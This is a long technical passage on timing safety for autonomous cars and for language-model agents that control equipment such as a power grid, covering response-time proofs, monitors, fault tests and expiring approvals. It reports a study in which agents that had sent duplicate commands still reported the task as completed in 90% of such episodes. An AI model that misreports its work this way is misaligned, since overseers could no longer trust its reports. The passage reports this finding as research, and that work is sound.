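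Operators can guard against the kind of failure suspected in Wuhan by limiting what can stop a whole fleet at once. A lost connection to the operator's servers shouldn't by itself make every car stop where it is. Each car could finish its current stretch of road, park and refuse new passengers. The operator can also install software and map updates on a few cars first, then on larger groups, so that a bad update can't disable the whole fleet. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily.

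Sometimes an operator has to stop every car quickly, for example after discovering that the software can't detect cyclists. The stop command should still let cars pull over to the roadside using whatever abilities remain safe. It should also require approval from two people or two independent systems, because a false command could stop the whole fleet needlessly.

Finally, operators should test these arrangements under the largest load that one event could cause. In a simulation, they can turn off every traffic signal in a district, let all the cars there request help, and measure how many stop in traffic and for how long. They can repeat the test with half the remote assistants missing, or with no connection at all. A smaller exercise on real roads, with safety drivers in the cars, would show whether the simulation missed anything.

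The test should include the phone line for first responders. In San Francisco, the surge delayed answers on that line as well as to the cars, so dispatchers couldn't get help when they needed cars moved. A separate team for the line would prevent this only if the operator doesn't reassign them to the cars' requests during a surge.

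## Verifying that late outputs stay harmless

A simulated blackout tests a fleet against one event that its engineers thought of, while mathematical analysis can cover every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has simulated. The strongest result is a proof that no output is ever late. If engineers can't prove this, they can try to prove that the machine stays safe despite some late outputs, and then use monitoring and tests to check the proofs' assumptions.

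### Proving that every task finishes on time

Response-time analysis gives an upper bound on the time from when a task is ready to run until it finishes. If urgent tasks can interrupt less urgent ones, a task's longest response time R is the smallest solution of

R = C + B + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

C is the task's own worst-case execution time, and B is the longest it can wait for less urgent work that has already started. The sum covers the more urgent tasks, where task j takes up to Cⱼ and runs every Tⱼ. The brackets round up to give the number of times task j can run during R.

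R appears on both sides of the equation, so engineers solve it iteratively, as the textbook *Real Time Systems Design And Analysis* explains. They start with a low value of R, such as C + B, compute the right-hand side, and use the result as the new R until it stops changing. If R keeps growing, the equation has no solution, and the task's response time has no bound.

Suppose a control task needs 2 ms on a GPU every 10 ms and must finish before its next run is due. It is the most urgent task, so the sum is zero. The GPU also runs a 12 ms kernel that nothing can interrupt. If the kernel starts just before the control task is ready, R = 2 + 12 = 14 ms, which is 4 ms too late. If the kernel runs ten times a second, the two tasks together use only 32% of the GPU's time, so a low average load doesn't rule out missed deadlines.

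Splitting the kernel into 3 ms slices cuts R to 5 ms. If a more urgent 1 ms safety check also runs every 5 ms, repeating the calculation raises R from 5 to 6 to 7 ms, where it stays because the check can run twice in 7 ms. The control task still meets its deadline.

*Response Time Upper Bounds for Fixed Priority Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Burns, 2008) derives simpler upper bounds on response time that also allow for blocking, jitter in when tasks become ready, and tasks that can't be interrupted. The time to compute these bounds grows linearly with the number of tasks, so engineers can apply them to large commercial systems.

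Sharing a GPU makes the analysis harder. A task typically starts on a processor core, sends work to the GPU, and waits. *A Server-based Approach for Predictable GPU Access with Improved Analysis* (2017) points out that existing methods treated this wait as a fixed number, although it depends on what other tasks send to the GPU. It also notes that researchers had found errors in earlier analyses of tasks that pause this way, so a published formula may not be safe.

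NVIDIA's software lets programs send kernels to the GPU in parallel streams, but according to *RTGPU* (2021), concurrent tasks still run one after another. *GCAPS* (2024) analyses worst-case response times under two drivers for NVIDIA's Tegra chips. The default driver makes programs take turns, and a modified one lets urgent programs interrupt others. These analyses need a worst-case time for every piece of GPU work, which is hard to establish on a closed GPU.

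Engineers who lack such times can instead calculate the probability of a missed deadline. When execution times are fixed, it is enough to check the case in which all tasks become ready at once, which is the worst case. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring Busy Period for Worst-Case Deadline Failure Probability Analysis* that checking only this case is not safe when execution times are random, so their method also examines other starting points.

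### Surviving a limited number of misses

The control task that waits behind the 12 ms kernel can miss every second deadline, but never two in a row. It misses a deadline if the kernel starts less than 4 ms before the task is ready. The next run is already waiting when the late one ends, so it starts before any new kernel and meets its deadline, finishing within 6 ms of becoming ready.

A weakly-hard constraint allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive cycles. Some papers count the deadlines met instead. The engineer has to find out whether the machine stays safe under every pattern of misses the constraint allows.

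Suppose a car is slightly off the centre of its lane. Its deviation shrinks to 0.6 times its previous value in each cycle when a command arrives on time, and grows to 1.1 times in each cycle when none does. Even if four of every five commands are late or missing, the deviation shrinks overall, because 0.6 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 0.88. But if those four cycles come first, the deviation grows by 46% before it shrinks.

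If the car starts 0.5 m off centre and crosses the lane marking at 0.7 m, these are the results:

| Misses allowed | Deviation after each full pattern | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in any 2 cycles | 0.66 times as large | 0.55 m |
| 3 in any 4 | 0.80 times | 0.67 m |
| 4 in any 5 | 0.88 times | 0.73 m |
| 5 in any 6 | 0.97 times | 0.81 m |
| 6 in any 7 | 1.06 times | grows without limit |

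The controller is stable with up to five misses in six, but it keeps the car in its lane only with up to three in four. Stability is a liveness property, meaning the deviation eventually dies out, but the car can leave its lane before then.

Late cycles can come in bursts, so the average miss rate is not enough to verify that late outputs stay harmless. Thirty misses in a row would multiply the deviation by 17.

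A real car has several quantities to control, such as its position in the lane and its heading, and the order of hits and misses then matters as well as their number. A hundred cycles allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to try. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, describe ways to bound the deviation without trying them all. The most precise one works like this:

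1. Try every allowed pattern over a short stretch, such as 16 cycles.
2. Enclose all the states the machine could have reached in simple shapes, with a separate shape for each number of misses just before the stretch ended.
3. Start the next stretch from these shapes and repeat.

The shapes include some states that the machine can't reach, so the result may be too high but never too low.

They applied this method to a model of a small racing car whose controller runs every 20 ms. After a miss, the software stopped the late computation and set the command to zero. The car had to stay within 0.01 of its ideal path, in the model's units. If it never missed two deadlines in a row, the upper bound on its deviation was 0.0070. With up to two misses in a row, the bound rose to 0.0169, although the car was still stable. This doesn't prove that two misses in a row are dangerous, because the bound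 may be too high, but the engineer can't claim they are safe.

Xu and colleagues also compared four responses to a missed deadline on four systems, including aircraft pitch control, electric steering and a racing car. The software either held the last command or set it to zero, and either stopped the late computation or let it finish and skipped the next one. All the combinations were stable, but their deviation bounds differed widely. Stopping the late computation always gave the lowest bound. Holding the last command was better for the aircraft and the racing car from all 100 starting states, while setting it to zero was slightly better for the steering.

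Trying all the patterns in even a short stretch can take a long time. For five controllers that shared one processor, Xu and colleagues instead sampled patterns at random and found a workable schedule in 13.5 s, while the exhaustive method took 89 minutes. Their test supports the claim that at least 99% of sampled patterns stay within the bound, so a dangerous pattern could be among the other 1%. They therefore calculated the exact deviations for the final schedule. This calculation works if the engineer decides in advance which deadlines to miss, but not if stalls come at random.

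They report that the schedule passed this final check. However, their results show a deviation of 0.157 for one of the five systems, a DC motor, which exceeds its limit of 0.1. Anyone reusing the example should repeat that calculation.

Engineers can also let a control system miss deadlines deliberately to make time for other work. *REPOSE* (2026) uses weakly-hard limits to fit security checks into a control system, and runs a check only when a task behaves abnormally. Deliberate and accidental misses count toward the same limit. If the controller can tolerate one miss in five cycles and a security check causes that miss, a delayed image in the next cycle would cause a second and exceed the limit.

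### Tracing every state a network can reach

The deviation bounds that Xu and colleagues computed are for machines and controllers described by linear equations, which doesn't include a neural network. Reachability analysis can handle a network by following a whole set of states at once. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes two steps that repeat in each control interval:

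1. Bound every command that the network could output for any state in the current set.
2. Compute every state that the machine could reach by holding one of those commands until the next interval.

If none of the resulting sets touches an obstacle, no state in the starting set leads to a collision during the time analysed. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) follows the same steps but uses shapes that can fit a curved set more closely than boxes do.

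To include a delay, engineers add the commands that have not yet taken effect to the machine's state. Suppose a car is coasting at between 10.0 and 10.2 m/s, the control interval is 0.1 s, and the network commands braking at between 3 and 4 m/s². After one interval, its speed is in one of these ranges:

| Arrival of the braking command | Possible speed after 0.1 s |
|---|---|
| On time | 9.6 to 9.9 m/s |
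| One interval late | 10.0 to 10.2 m/s |
| Either | 9.6 to 10.2 m/s |

Not knowing whether the command is on time doubles the width of the range from 0.3 to 0.6 m/s. The next interval starts from this wider range, so the network's possible commands vary more. After enough intervals, the set may touch an obstacle that the real car would never hit. The analysis then fails to prove safety, even though it hasn't found a crash.

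The yearly ARCH competition shows what such tools can handle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and the same 12 test problems as in 2025. In one problem, a network controls a car's acceleration while the car ahead slows down. The model has six state variables, and the network has five layers of 20 neurons. The tools have to show that the car keeps a safe distance for 5 s. In another problem, a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons drives a simple vehicle.

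The cruise-control network has roughly 2,000 weights, while a language model such as Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion. The cruise-control network also receives the distance and speeds directly, which are far simpler inputs than a camera picture. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot yet apply these methods to the very large networks in many real-world uses.

The competition's general model also simplifies timing. It samples the state at intervals but leaves out the network's computing time. One of the tools, immrax, doesn't support sampling, so its results are for a network that updates its command continuously. A proof for such a network doesn't cover one whose commands arrive 0.2 s later.

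In *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, Montazeri and Siami (2025) enclose the network's output between two linear functions and check conditions that guarantee stability for any constant delay. For an example with three state variables, their check took about 0.05 ms, while an existing method took 2.2 s for one setting and failed to certify another. The existing method's calculation also grows with the delay.

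The controller in this example tolerates a delay of any length because the disturbance that would destabilise the machine arrives with the same delay as the command that cancels it. This doesn't contradict the delay limit for unstable machines such as a pendulum, which starts to fall at once, no matter when the command arrives. The result doesn't apply to delays that vary, and it doesn't limit how far the machine strays before it settles.

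Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by first proving which commands are safe, whatever controller produces them. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does this for a car in one highway lane with other cars ahead or behind. It proves that the car never collides, however long the trip, even if its reaction time and braking force vary within the model's limits. As with RSS, someone still has to show that the real car reacts within the assumed time.

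*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug delivery, explains how earlier work extended such a proof to a network. Researchers derived a specification from the proven set of safe commands, and any network that meets the specification has the same guarantee. If the network is too large to verify this way, a Simplex decision module can test each command against the safe set while the machine runs. That module and the fallback controller can both be small enough for response-time analysis.

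### Checking a time limit while the machine runs

Engineers can write a time limit as a formula in timed temporal logic and let software check it against a log or a live stream of events. For the car and the crate, the bounded-response formula is

G( obstacle → F[0, 0.5 s] brake )

G means "at every moment", and F[0, 0.5 s] means "at some moment within the next half-second". The formula requires the brakes to act within 0.5 s whenever an obstacle appears.

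A monitor that has received only part of the trip can't always decide between true and false, so it needs a third verdict:

| Time | Event | Verdict for this obstacle | Verdict for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 s | A crate lands | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 10.4 s | The brakes act | True | Not yet known |
| 20.0 s | Another crate lands | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Just after 20.5 s | The brakes have not acted | False | False |

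Once the verdict for the trip is false, it stays false. A true verdict is possible only when the trip ends, because another obstacle might appear before then.

The monitor is simple to build. It only has to store the time when the oldest unanswered obstacle appeared, because one braking action answers every pending obstacle. Like a watchdog, it also needs its own timer. Without one, it would never return a verdict of false if the car's computer stopped sending outputs.

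Measurement errors can also make a verdict uncertain. If the clocks can differ by up to 20 ms and the log shows braking after 0.49 s, the true time lies between 0.47 and 0.51 s. The monitor should record "not known" instead of counting this as a success. It should also record "not known" if the log has a gap where the braking message might have been.

The formula's largest weakness is that "obstacle" means an obstacle recorded in the log. If the network reports the obstacles and detects the crate 0.4 s late, the monitor starts counting 0.4 s late and accepts braking as late as 0.9 s after the crate lands. If the network never detects the crate, the formula is true because the log contains no obstacle. The start time should come from a separate sensor or, after the trip, from people who review the recording.

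A false verdict comes too late to prevent the violation, so this monitor can't replace a watchdog. But it can check during the trip whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. If a proof allows no more than one missed deadline in a row, the monitor can make the car slow down at the second consecutive miss.

### Causing delays on purpose

Proofs and monitors can both rest on a wrong picture of how the machine behaves during a stall. To check this, engineers can insert delays, freezes and lost messages between the components and observe what happens. Different patterns reveal different weaknesses:

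| Pattern | Example | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | 100 to 200 ms, in steps of 10 ms | Sudden loss of steering control |
| Burst | 30 late commands in a row | A timeout chosen for isolated delays |
| Freeze | The same picture with new timestamps | A monitor that relies on timestamps alone |
| Silence | The network stops in a bend | A fallback that can only brake in a straight line |
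| Lost messages | Exactly 16 in a row | A message counter that repeats after 16 |
| Recovery | Old commands arrive together after a stall | A controller that carries out stale commands |
| Overload | Another program fills the processor | A fallback that stalls with the network |

A stall's start time matters as much as its length. In a 10 s scene with ten commands a second, an engineer can test stalls of ten different lengths starting at each of the 100 cycles, which takes 1,000 simulated runs. If only one of the 100 starting points leads to a crash, a random test that picks a starting point 100 times has a 37% chance of missing it.

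Simulators often leave out real delays, so engineers should repeat the worst simulated runs on the car's actual computer, then try a few with the whole car on a closed track. They should also repeat any pattern that came close to the limit in the weakly-hard analysis, because that analysis used a simplified model of the car.

Ordinary driving without inserted faults shows how often real stalls happen, but it takes a very long time to support a low failure rate. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives the number of failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence:

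T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours | One car driving non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the required number of test hours rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. Those hours also have to represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

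Engineers can shorten the test by inserting faults. Suppose the goal is at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and 3,000 hours without a stall support a rate of at most one stall in 1,000 hours. To meet the goal, the fallback can fail in at most one of every 10,000 stalls. To support that rate, it must handle about 30,000 inserted stalls without a dangerous failure, which takes 500 hours at one stall a minute.

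If two results each have 95% confidence, the combined result has at least 90% confidence. Inserting stalls works as a shortcut only if they resemble real ones. Tests that only pause the network's process tell engineers nothing about a power fault that stops both the network and the fallback.

### The safety case for timing

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For timing, the main claim could be that late or missing outputs cause a collision at most once in 10 million hours, on certain roads and below a certain speed. Each piece of evidence depends on an assumption that somebody has to check:

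| Evidence | What it supports | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction-budget calculation | The deadline is short enough | The car detects hazards at the stated distance and brakes as hard as expected |
| Response-time analysis | Tasks finish on time | The worst-case times are correct and no task is missing |
| Weakly-hard analysis | The car survives some misses | The misses follow the stated pattern and the model matches the car |
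| Reachability analysis or proof of safe commands | The car stays clear of obstacles | Delays and other road users stay within the model's limits |
| Watchdog and fallback tests | The car survives a stall | The same fault doesn't disable the network and the fallback |
| Monitoring logs | The car met its time limits in use | The clocks agree and a separate source records the hazards |
| Fault-insertion tests | The design handles realistic faults | The inserted faults resemble real ones |
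| Failure-free hours | Failures are rare | The software and conditions stay the same |

For a large network on a closed GPU, the response-time and reachability rows may contain no proof about the network itself. The safety case then depends mainly on the fallback, so the proofs should cover the fallback and the switch that activates it.

The separate results also have to fit together. For example, the proof of safe commands may assume a reaction time of 0.5 s from the moment a crate lands, while the response-time analysis shows that the software finishes within 0.45 s of receiving a picture. That analysis leaves out the wait for the next picture, which can take 0.1 s, and the 0.2 s the brakes need to build up force. The total can reach 0.75 s, so the proof doesn't apply.

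Prebet and colleagues found a mismatch of this sort between the written specification and the simulator in their highway study. They tried to fix the inconsistencies but still found many counterexamples, which they consider a sign of problems in the simulated training environment. *Vancomycert* identifies a related difficulty in carrying a result from an automatic network checker into a separate proof program without losing the grounds for trusting it. A safety case should therefore state the units, start point and software version for each time value it passes from one analysis to another.

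It should also state which changes invalidate which evidence. A new network with the same structure may run just as fast but can output different commands, so engineers have to repeat the reachability analysis and the driving tests. A new graphics driver should not change the network's calculations, but it can alter every measured time. A heavier load lengthens the braking distance, so engineers have to redo the work from the reaction budget onward.

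## Language-model agents that act against the clock

Timing proofs need a limit on how long each step can take, and the steps of a language-model agent rarely have one. Such an agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a command to another computer, and reads the result. The number of rounds depends on the task, and a tool call may have to wait for a system that the agent's developers don't control.

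A hypothetical agent assists the operator of a power grid. At 14:00 a storm knocks out a line, and a neighbouring line now carries a current it can withstand for only 15 minutes. The agent has to work out a remedy, get the operator's approval and send commands to switches and power stations before 14:15.

### Where the time goes

Agent workloads differ in what takes up their running time. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the language model's computation took 71 to 98% of the running time. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), other components took most of it, and runs lasted from seconds to several hours. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports that tool calls took 13 to 48%.

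For a deadline, the slowest calls matter more than these shares. *SPORK* (2026) reports that the median tool call in a web-research benchmark took 1.19 s, but that one call in 20 took 70 s or longer. The more calls an agent makes in a row, the likelier it is to run into a slow one. If each of n calls independently has a chance p of running long, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

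If each call has a 1% chance of running long, about 5% of decisions that use five calls will contain a long call, as will 18% of those that use 20. At the web benchmark's rate of one long call in 20, 23% of five-call decisions will contain one.

Many calls can also be slow at the same time. Most agents use a model on a provider's servers, where requests may wait in a queue. A rate limit, which caps how much one customer can send, makes the agent pause until its allowance renews, and an outage stops it altogether. If several grid companies' agents call the same provider during a storm, the queue could grow just when they need answers, as it did for Waymo's remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout.

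Waiting for a person to approve an action adds further delay. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that tool calls in Codex could take far longer from start to finish than the tool itself ran, and recommends faster automatic approval among other remedies. A grid operator in a storm may need minutes just to read the request. A token budget limits only the model's share of the total time, so the grid agent needs a timer that runs from when the line fails until the switch moves.

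### Tests in which the world does not wait

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) had agents play three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake to food that soon vanishes, and cooking with a partner. The game advanced one step each time the model had generated a set number of tokens. If the agent had no action ready, by default it kept moving in the same direction or stood idle.

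An agent that always finished its reasoning scored 0.92 out of 1 when each game step allowed time for 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when it allowed time for 4,000. A quick agent kept up at any speed, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. A combined agent, which ran both at once and let the quick model read the slow one's unfinished reasoning, did best under pressure, scoring 0.58 at the fastest pace and 0.50 on the hard games. The models were slow by current standards, taking about three minutes to generate 4,000 tokens.

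Newer models show the same pattern on a shorter timescale. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per reply, with Jev, a "decision model" that chooses from a list of actions in about half a second without writing out any reasoning. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six video games when the game paused for each reply. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. No model they tested averaged more than 16.62, so fast replies alone aren't enough to play well.

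Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, measured the share of time during which an application's current decision is right. One of their scenarios is software that has to pause a call recording while a customer reads out card details. Suppose the right decision changes from time to time, giving K separate stretches in a period of T seconds. A model that is always right but takes L seconds to answer then has the right decision in force for at most

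1 − KL/T

of the time, if L is shorter than every stretch. With 20 stretches in two minutes and a latency of 2 s, that is 67%. OpenAI's Astra was 99.9% accurate when time didn't count, but its decisions were right only 49.5% of the time in the live test. Jev was 62.4% accurate and scored 58.5%. These latencies leave out failed requests and the waits before retrying them, so an agent in the middle of an outage would do worse.

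*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of recent models, tested 12 models on 50 tasks on simulated websites and in games, such as winning an auction before it closes. The best success rate was 44%, and the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. People completed 72% of the games, compared with 32% for the best agent. On the web tasks, people completed only 7%, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra. The web tasks came with long, unfamiliar instructions, which agents read much faster than people.

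An AI judge attributed 41% of the failed runs to timing. In a board game that allowed 10 s per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates and answered after 12.5 s. In another task, an agent correctly closed bookings for a cancelled cruise. An update then reopened them, but the agent moved on without closing them again, even though it had received the new screen.

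### When more thinking helped

Tang and colleagues ran six of the models at low and high reasoning effort. They either stopped the clock during each reply, let it run normally, or advanced it by one second for every 64 tokens so that slow servers made no difference. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Clock | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Stopped | 62% | 70% |
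| Claude Opus 5 | By tokens | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stopped | 42% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Normal | 16% | 8% |
| Kimi-K3 | By tokens | 24% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Normal | 6% | 8% |

More effort raised all six models' scores when the clock was stopped. When it was running, more effort raised some models' scores and lowered others, although a two-point difference is only one task in 50.

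The effect of answering quickly seems to depend largely on how bad the quick answers are. When Lin and Wang switched off reasoning in the models Terra and Luna, Terra's untimed accuracy fell from 96% to 82%, but its live score rose from 52% to 56%, which is within the variation between runs. Luna's untimed accuracy fell from 90% to 44%, and its live score fell from 46% to 31%. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on financial trading and the video game *Street Fighter*, and likewise found that the best balance between speed and quality differed from task to task.

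A model can also learn when to stop thinking. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on two games that kept running while it reasoned, slowly at first and then faster. They counted failures by action, such as stepping in front of a car, separately from failures by inaction, such as getting hit while still thinking. These are the results for a road-crossing task that the model hadn't trained on, with 50 tokens per step:

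| Training | Failed by inaction | Failed by action | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed token limit per answer | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Running clock, gradually faster | 19% | 12% | 69% |

The fixed limit got rid of late answers but replaced most of them with wrong ones. The third method did much better, but nobody can slow down a real grid while an agent learns, so training would have to happen in a simulator. Schneider and colleagues also tested only one small model in simple games.

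### When a command times out

Suppose the grid agent tells a power station to raise its output by 50 MW and gets no confirmation within 30 s. The command may have been lost, may have worked without the confirmation getting through, or may still be waiting in a queue. If the agent resends the command, the station could raise its output by 100 MW.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this problem on simulated office services, such as billing and email. The instructions told agents to do everything exactly once. Leading models still produced duplicates at these rates:

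| What happened to the command | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It worked, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 s after the agent sent it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the first case, the agents checked whether the command had worked before sending it again. In the second, the same check found nothing because the command hadn't arrived yet. Waiting rarely helped, and in all 123 delayed-command episodes in which an agent waited at least a minute before resending, resending caused a duplicate. Agents seldom knew about their duplicates, and they reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with one.

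Li proved that checking can't solve this problem if the delay has no known limit. A delayed command looks exactly like a lost one until it arrives, so an agent that eventually resends lost commands will also resend late ones. A monitor can have the same difficulty telling a stopped process from a slow one.

The usual remedy for duplicate commands is an idempotency key, a unique number that the agent attaches to a command and reuses when resending it. The receiver carries out the command for each key at most once. When Li made keys available for every command that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, and none of the 432 delayed commands that agents sent again with the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left out or changed the key.

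Ordinary software should attach the keys, because a model's choice of key can depend on small details of the prompt's wording. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the right key and an invalid one. The model reused the right key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose the right key. When there is no valid key, Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if there is proof that the first attempt has ended and had no effect.

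With a key, the power station raises its output by 50 MW only once, however often the agent resends the command. The station must store each key for longer than any command can be delayed. The agent could instead send "set output to 350 MW", which is harmless to repeat unless a delayed copy arrives after a newer command, such as "set output to 320 MW", and undoes it. The station must therefore also track the order in which the commands were sent and ignore old ones.

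### When the grid has changed

A command that was safe when the model received its input can be dangerous by the time it arrives. In one of Pan and colleagues' games, turning left was safe for the snake when the model received the board. The model took 0.82 s to reply, and by then the snake had moved to where turning left killed it.

Suppose the grid agent proposes at 14:03 to open a switch, which would move current from the overloaded line to line B. Line B fails at 14:05, and the operator approves the proposal at 14:07. Opening the switch would now black out a town.

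To prevent this, the command can carry conditions, such as "only if line B is in service and carries less than 300 MW, by measurements no more than 5 s old". The control system checks these conditions immediately before it opens the switch, and in this case it would refuse. The check protects only against changes that somebody thought to list. For example, the control system would still open the switch if a repair crew had started work beside it and the conditions didn't mention crews.

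### Authority that expires

The operator's approval can also go out of date if the task is finished or the instructions or situation have changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay.

Putting an expiry time on permissions limits the damage. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) ties each approval to a time window and a number of uses, and answers repeated requests with the existing record instead of a new permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) grants longer authority only as a series of short permissions, each of which must be renewed. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) also cancels a permission when the task changes or the risk rises.

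In the grid example, the operator could approve one use of the switch, with the approval expiring at 14:12. If the command gets stuck in a queue until 14:20, the switch ignores it. The switch's own controller has to check the time, because a check by the agent before sending wouldn't stop a command already on its way. Their clocks must also agree.

An approval can expire partway through an action that has several steps. If the plan is to close one switch and then open another, expiry between the two could leave the grid in a state that nobody planned. Either the control system should start only if there is time for both steps, or each step should leave the grid in an acceptable state. Very short approvals also mean more requests, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that tired operators may respond by granting broad, lasting approval.

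### When nobody answers

The agent asks for approval at 14:03. If the commands take 2 minutes to carry out and the engineers want another 2 minutes in reserve, the operator has until 14:11 to answer. The simulated human in Li's tests normally took 15 minutes, which would be too late.

If no answer comes, the system has to do something, and waiting is also a choice. Some hypothetical numbers show why no single default is always right:

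| | Chance of a blackout | People affected | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed with the plan | 5% (the plan is wrong) | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Do nothing, severe overload | 30% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Do nothing, slight overload | 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 |

Proceeding is far better than doing nothing if the overload is severe, but worse if it is slight. The agent shouldn't make this calculation alone, because a model that has misjudged the plan may also have misjudged the chances.

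It is better for the operators to agree on the default beforehand. If no one answers, they might let the agent shift up to 50 MW from one power station to another, since this relieves the line somewhat and is easy to reverse, but never let it open a switch. The request should go to a second operator after a few minutes. A simple timer outside the agent should trigger the default, so that it still works if the agent has stalled.

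*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* suggests that irreversible actions and repeated retries could trigger a human takeover. That is sensible when somebody is free to take over, but it doesn't help if the only operator is busy with another fault.

### Thinking beforehand and reacting locally

An agent can avoid some of these deadlines by thinking before the emergency. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections while the game was paused, and write short rules for Jev to follow. They kept only new rules that raised the score on separate tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score in live games, in which GPT-6.1-sol took no part, rose from 13.51 to 24.19.

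*System-One RSI* (Fu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with two commercial action games that couldn't be paused. Slow reasoning models wrote the control rules and labelled screenshots, and a decision model trained on those labels played with a median latency of about 230 ms. In one game, training raised its wins from two out of five to five out of five.

On a quiet afternoon, the grid agent could likewise prepare a response to the loss of each line, and the operator could approve the responses in advance. Preparing responses for 200 lines at 30 s each takes 1.7 hours. But storms often knock out more than one line, and preparing for all 19,900 possible pairs would take nearly seven days. Each response is also prepared for a certain demand for electricity, so the control system still has to check that the response's conditions hold before using it.

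For anything faster, the agent needs a local controller beneath it. Protective relays, which disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, already act locally and shouldn't wait for a language model. The agent can set targets for power stations every few minutes while a simple controller at each station keeps its output stable, rejects targets outside fixed limits, and returns to an agreed schedule if no new target arrives in time. The station then stays under control even if the agent stalls for an hour.

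The lower layer can also be a fast model that a slower one corrects. In Lin and Wang's test, the fast decision model Kev27B was right 62% of the time alone and 67% with the slower model Terra correcting it. Even their best combination, which used a different fast model, was right only 69% of the time. An engineer who needs a guarantee should therefore use a simple controller for the lower layer instead of a fast model.

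Fu and colleagues also describe staggered inference, which starts several copies of a model at different times. With three copies that each take 230 ms, an answer could arrive about every 77 ms. Their scheduler replaces pending actions when a newer plan arrives and drops the oldest action if the queue is full. They present the staggered timing as idealised rather than measured, and note that it fails if the server can't handle the extra requests.

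### What carries over from control engineering

Most of this evidence comes from games and from simulated websites and services. Vision-language-action models control real robot arms, and Huang and colleagues used such networks to drive a real van under a safety driver's supervision. But none of the experiments in this section put a general-purpose agent in charge of equipment that could injure people if a command came late. The grid agent is an illustration and does not describe current practice.

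Some methods for cars and robots should still work for such an agent, while others lack something they need:

| Method | Does it carry over to agents? |
|---|---|
| Reaction budget | Yes, if physics sets a deadline, as it does for the overloaded line |
| Measuring the whole chain | Yes, including tools, retries and approvals |
| Worst-case execution time | No, for a hosted model or a web search; a timeout has to replace it |
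| Watchdog and limits on the age of data | Yes, but progress on an open-ended task is hard to measure |
| Weakly-hard analysis | Only for a part that runs in regular cycles and has a mathematical model |
| Fallback controller | Yes, for a narrow function such as holding a power station's output |
| Known safe state | Only for some tasks |
| Recoverable set | Not for open-ended tasks |

The last two gaps are the most serious. A car can usually stop safely, but a power grid can't, because supply and demand have to balance every second. Stopping can be harmful even in office work. An agent that halts after taking a customer's payment but before placing the order leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started.

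Defining a recoverable set requires a list of possible states, a model of how they change and a fallback whose abilities are known. For a car that brakes for an obstacle, the inequality D ≥ v²/2b captures all three. An open-ended task has no such list of states, and some actions cannot be undone. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer still paid twice.

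Engineers can build something close to a recoverable set for part of the agent's work. Grid operators commonly plan so that the grid can survive the loss of any one line or power station, and software can test a proposed switching action against that rule before allowing it. Engineers have no comparable test for an email in which the agent asks a neighbouring grid company to disconnect a line.
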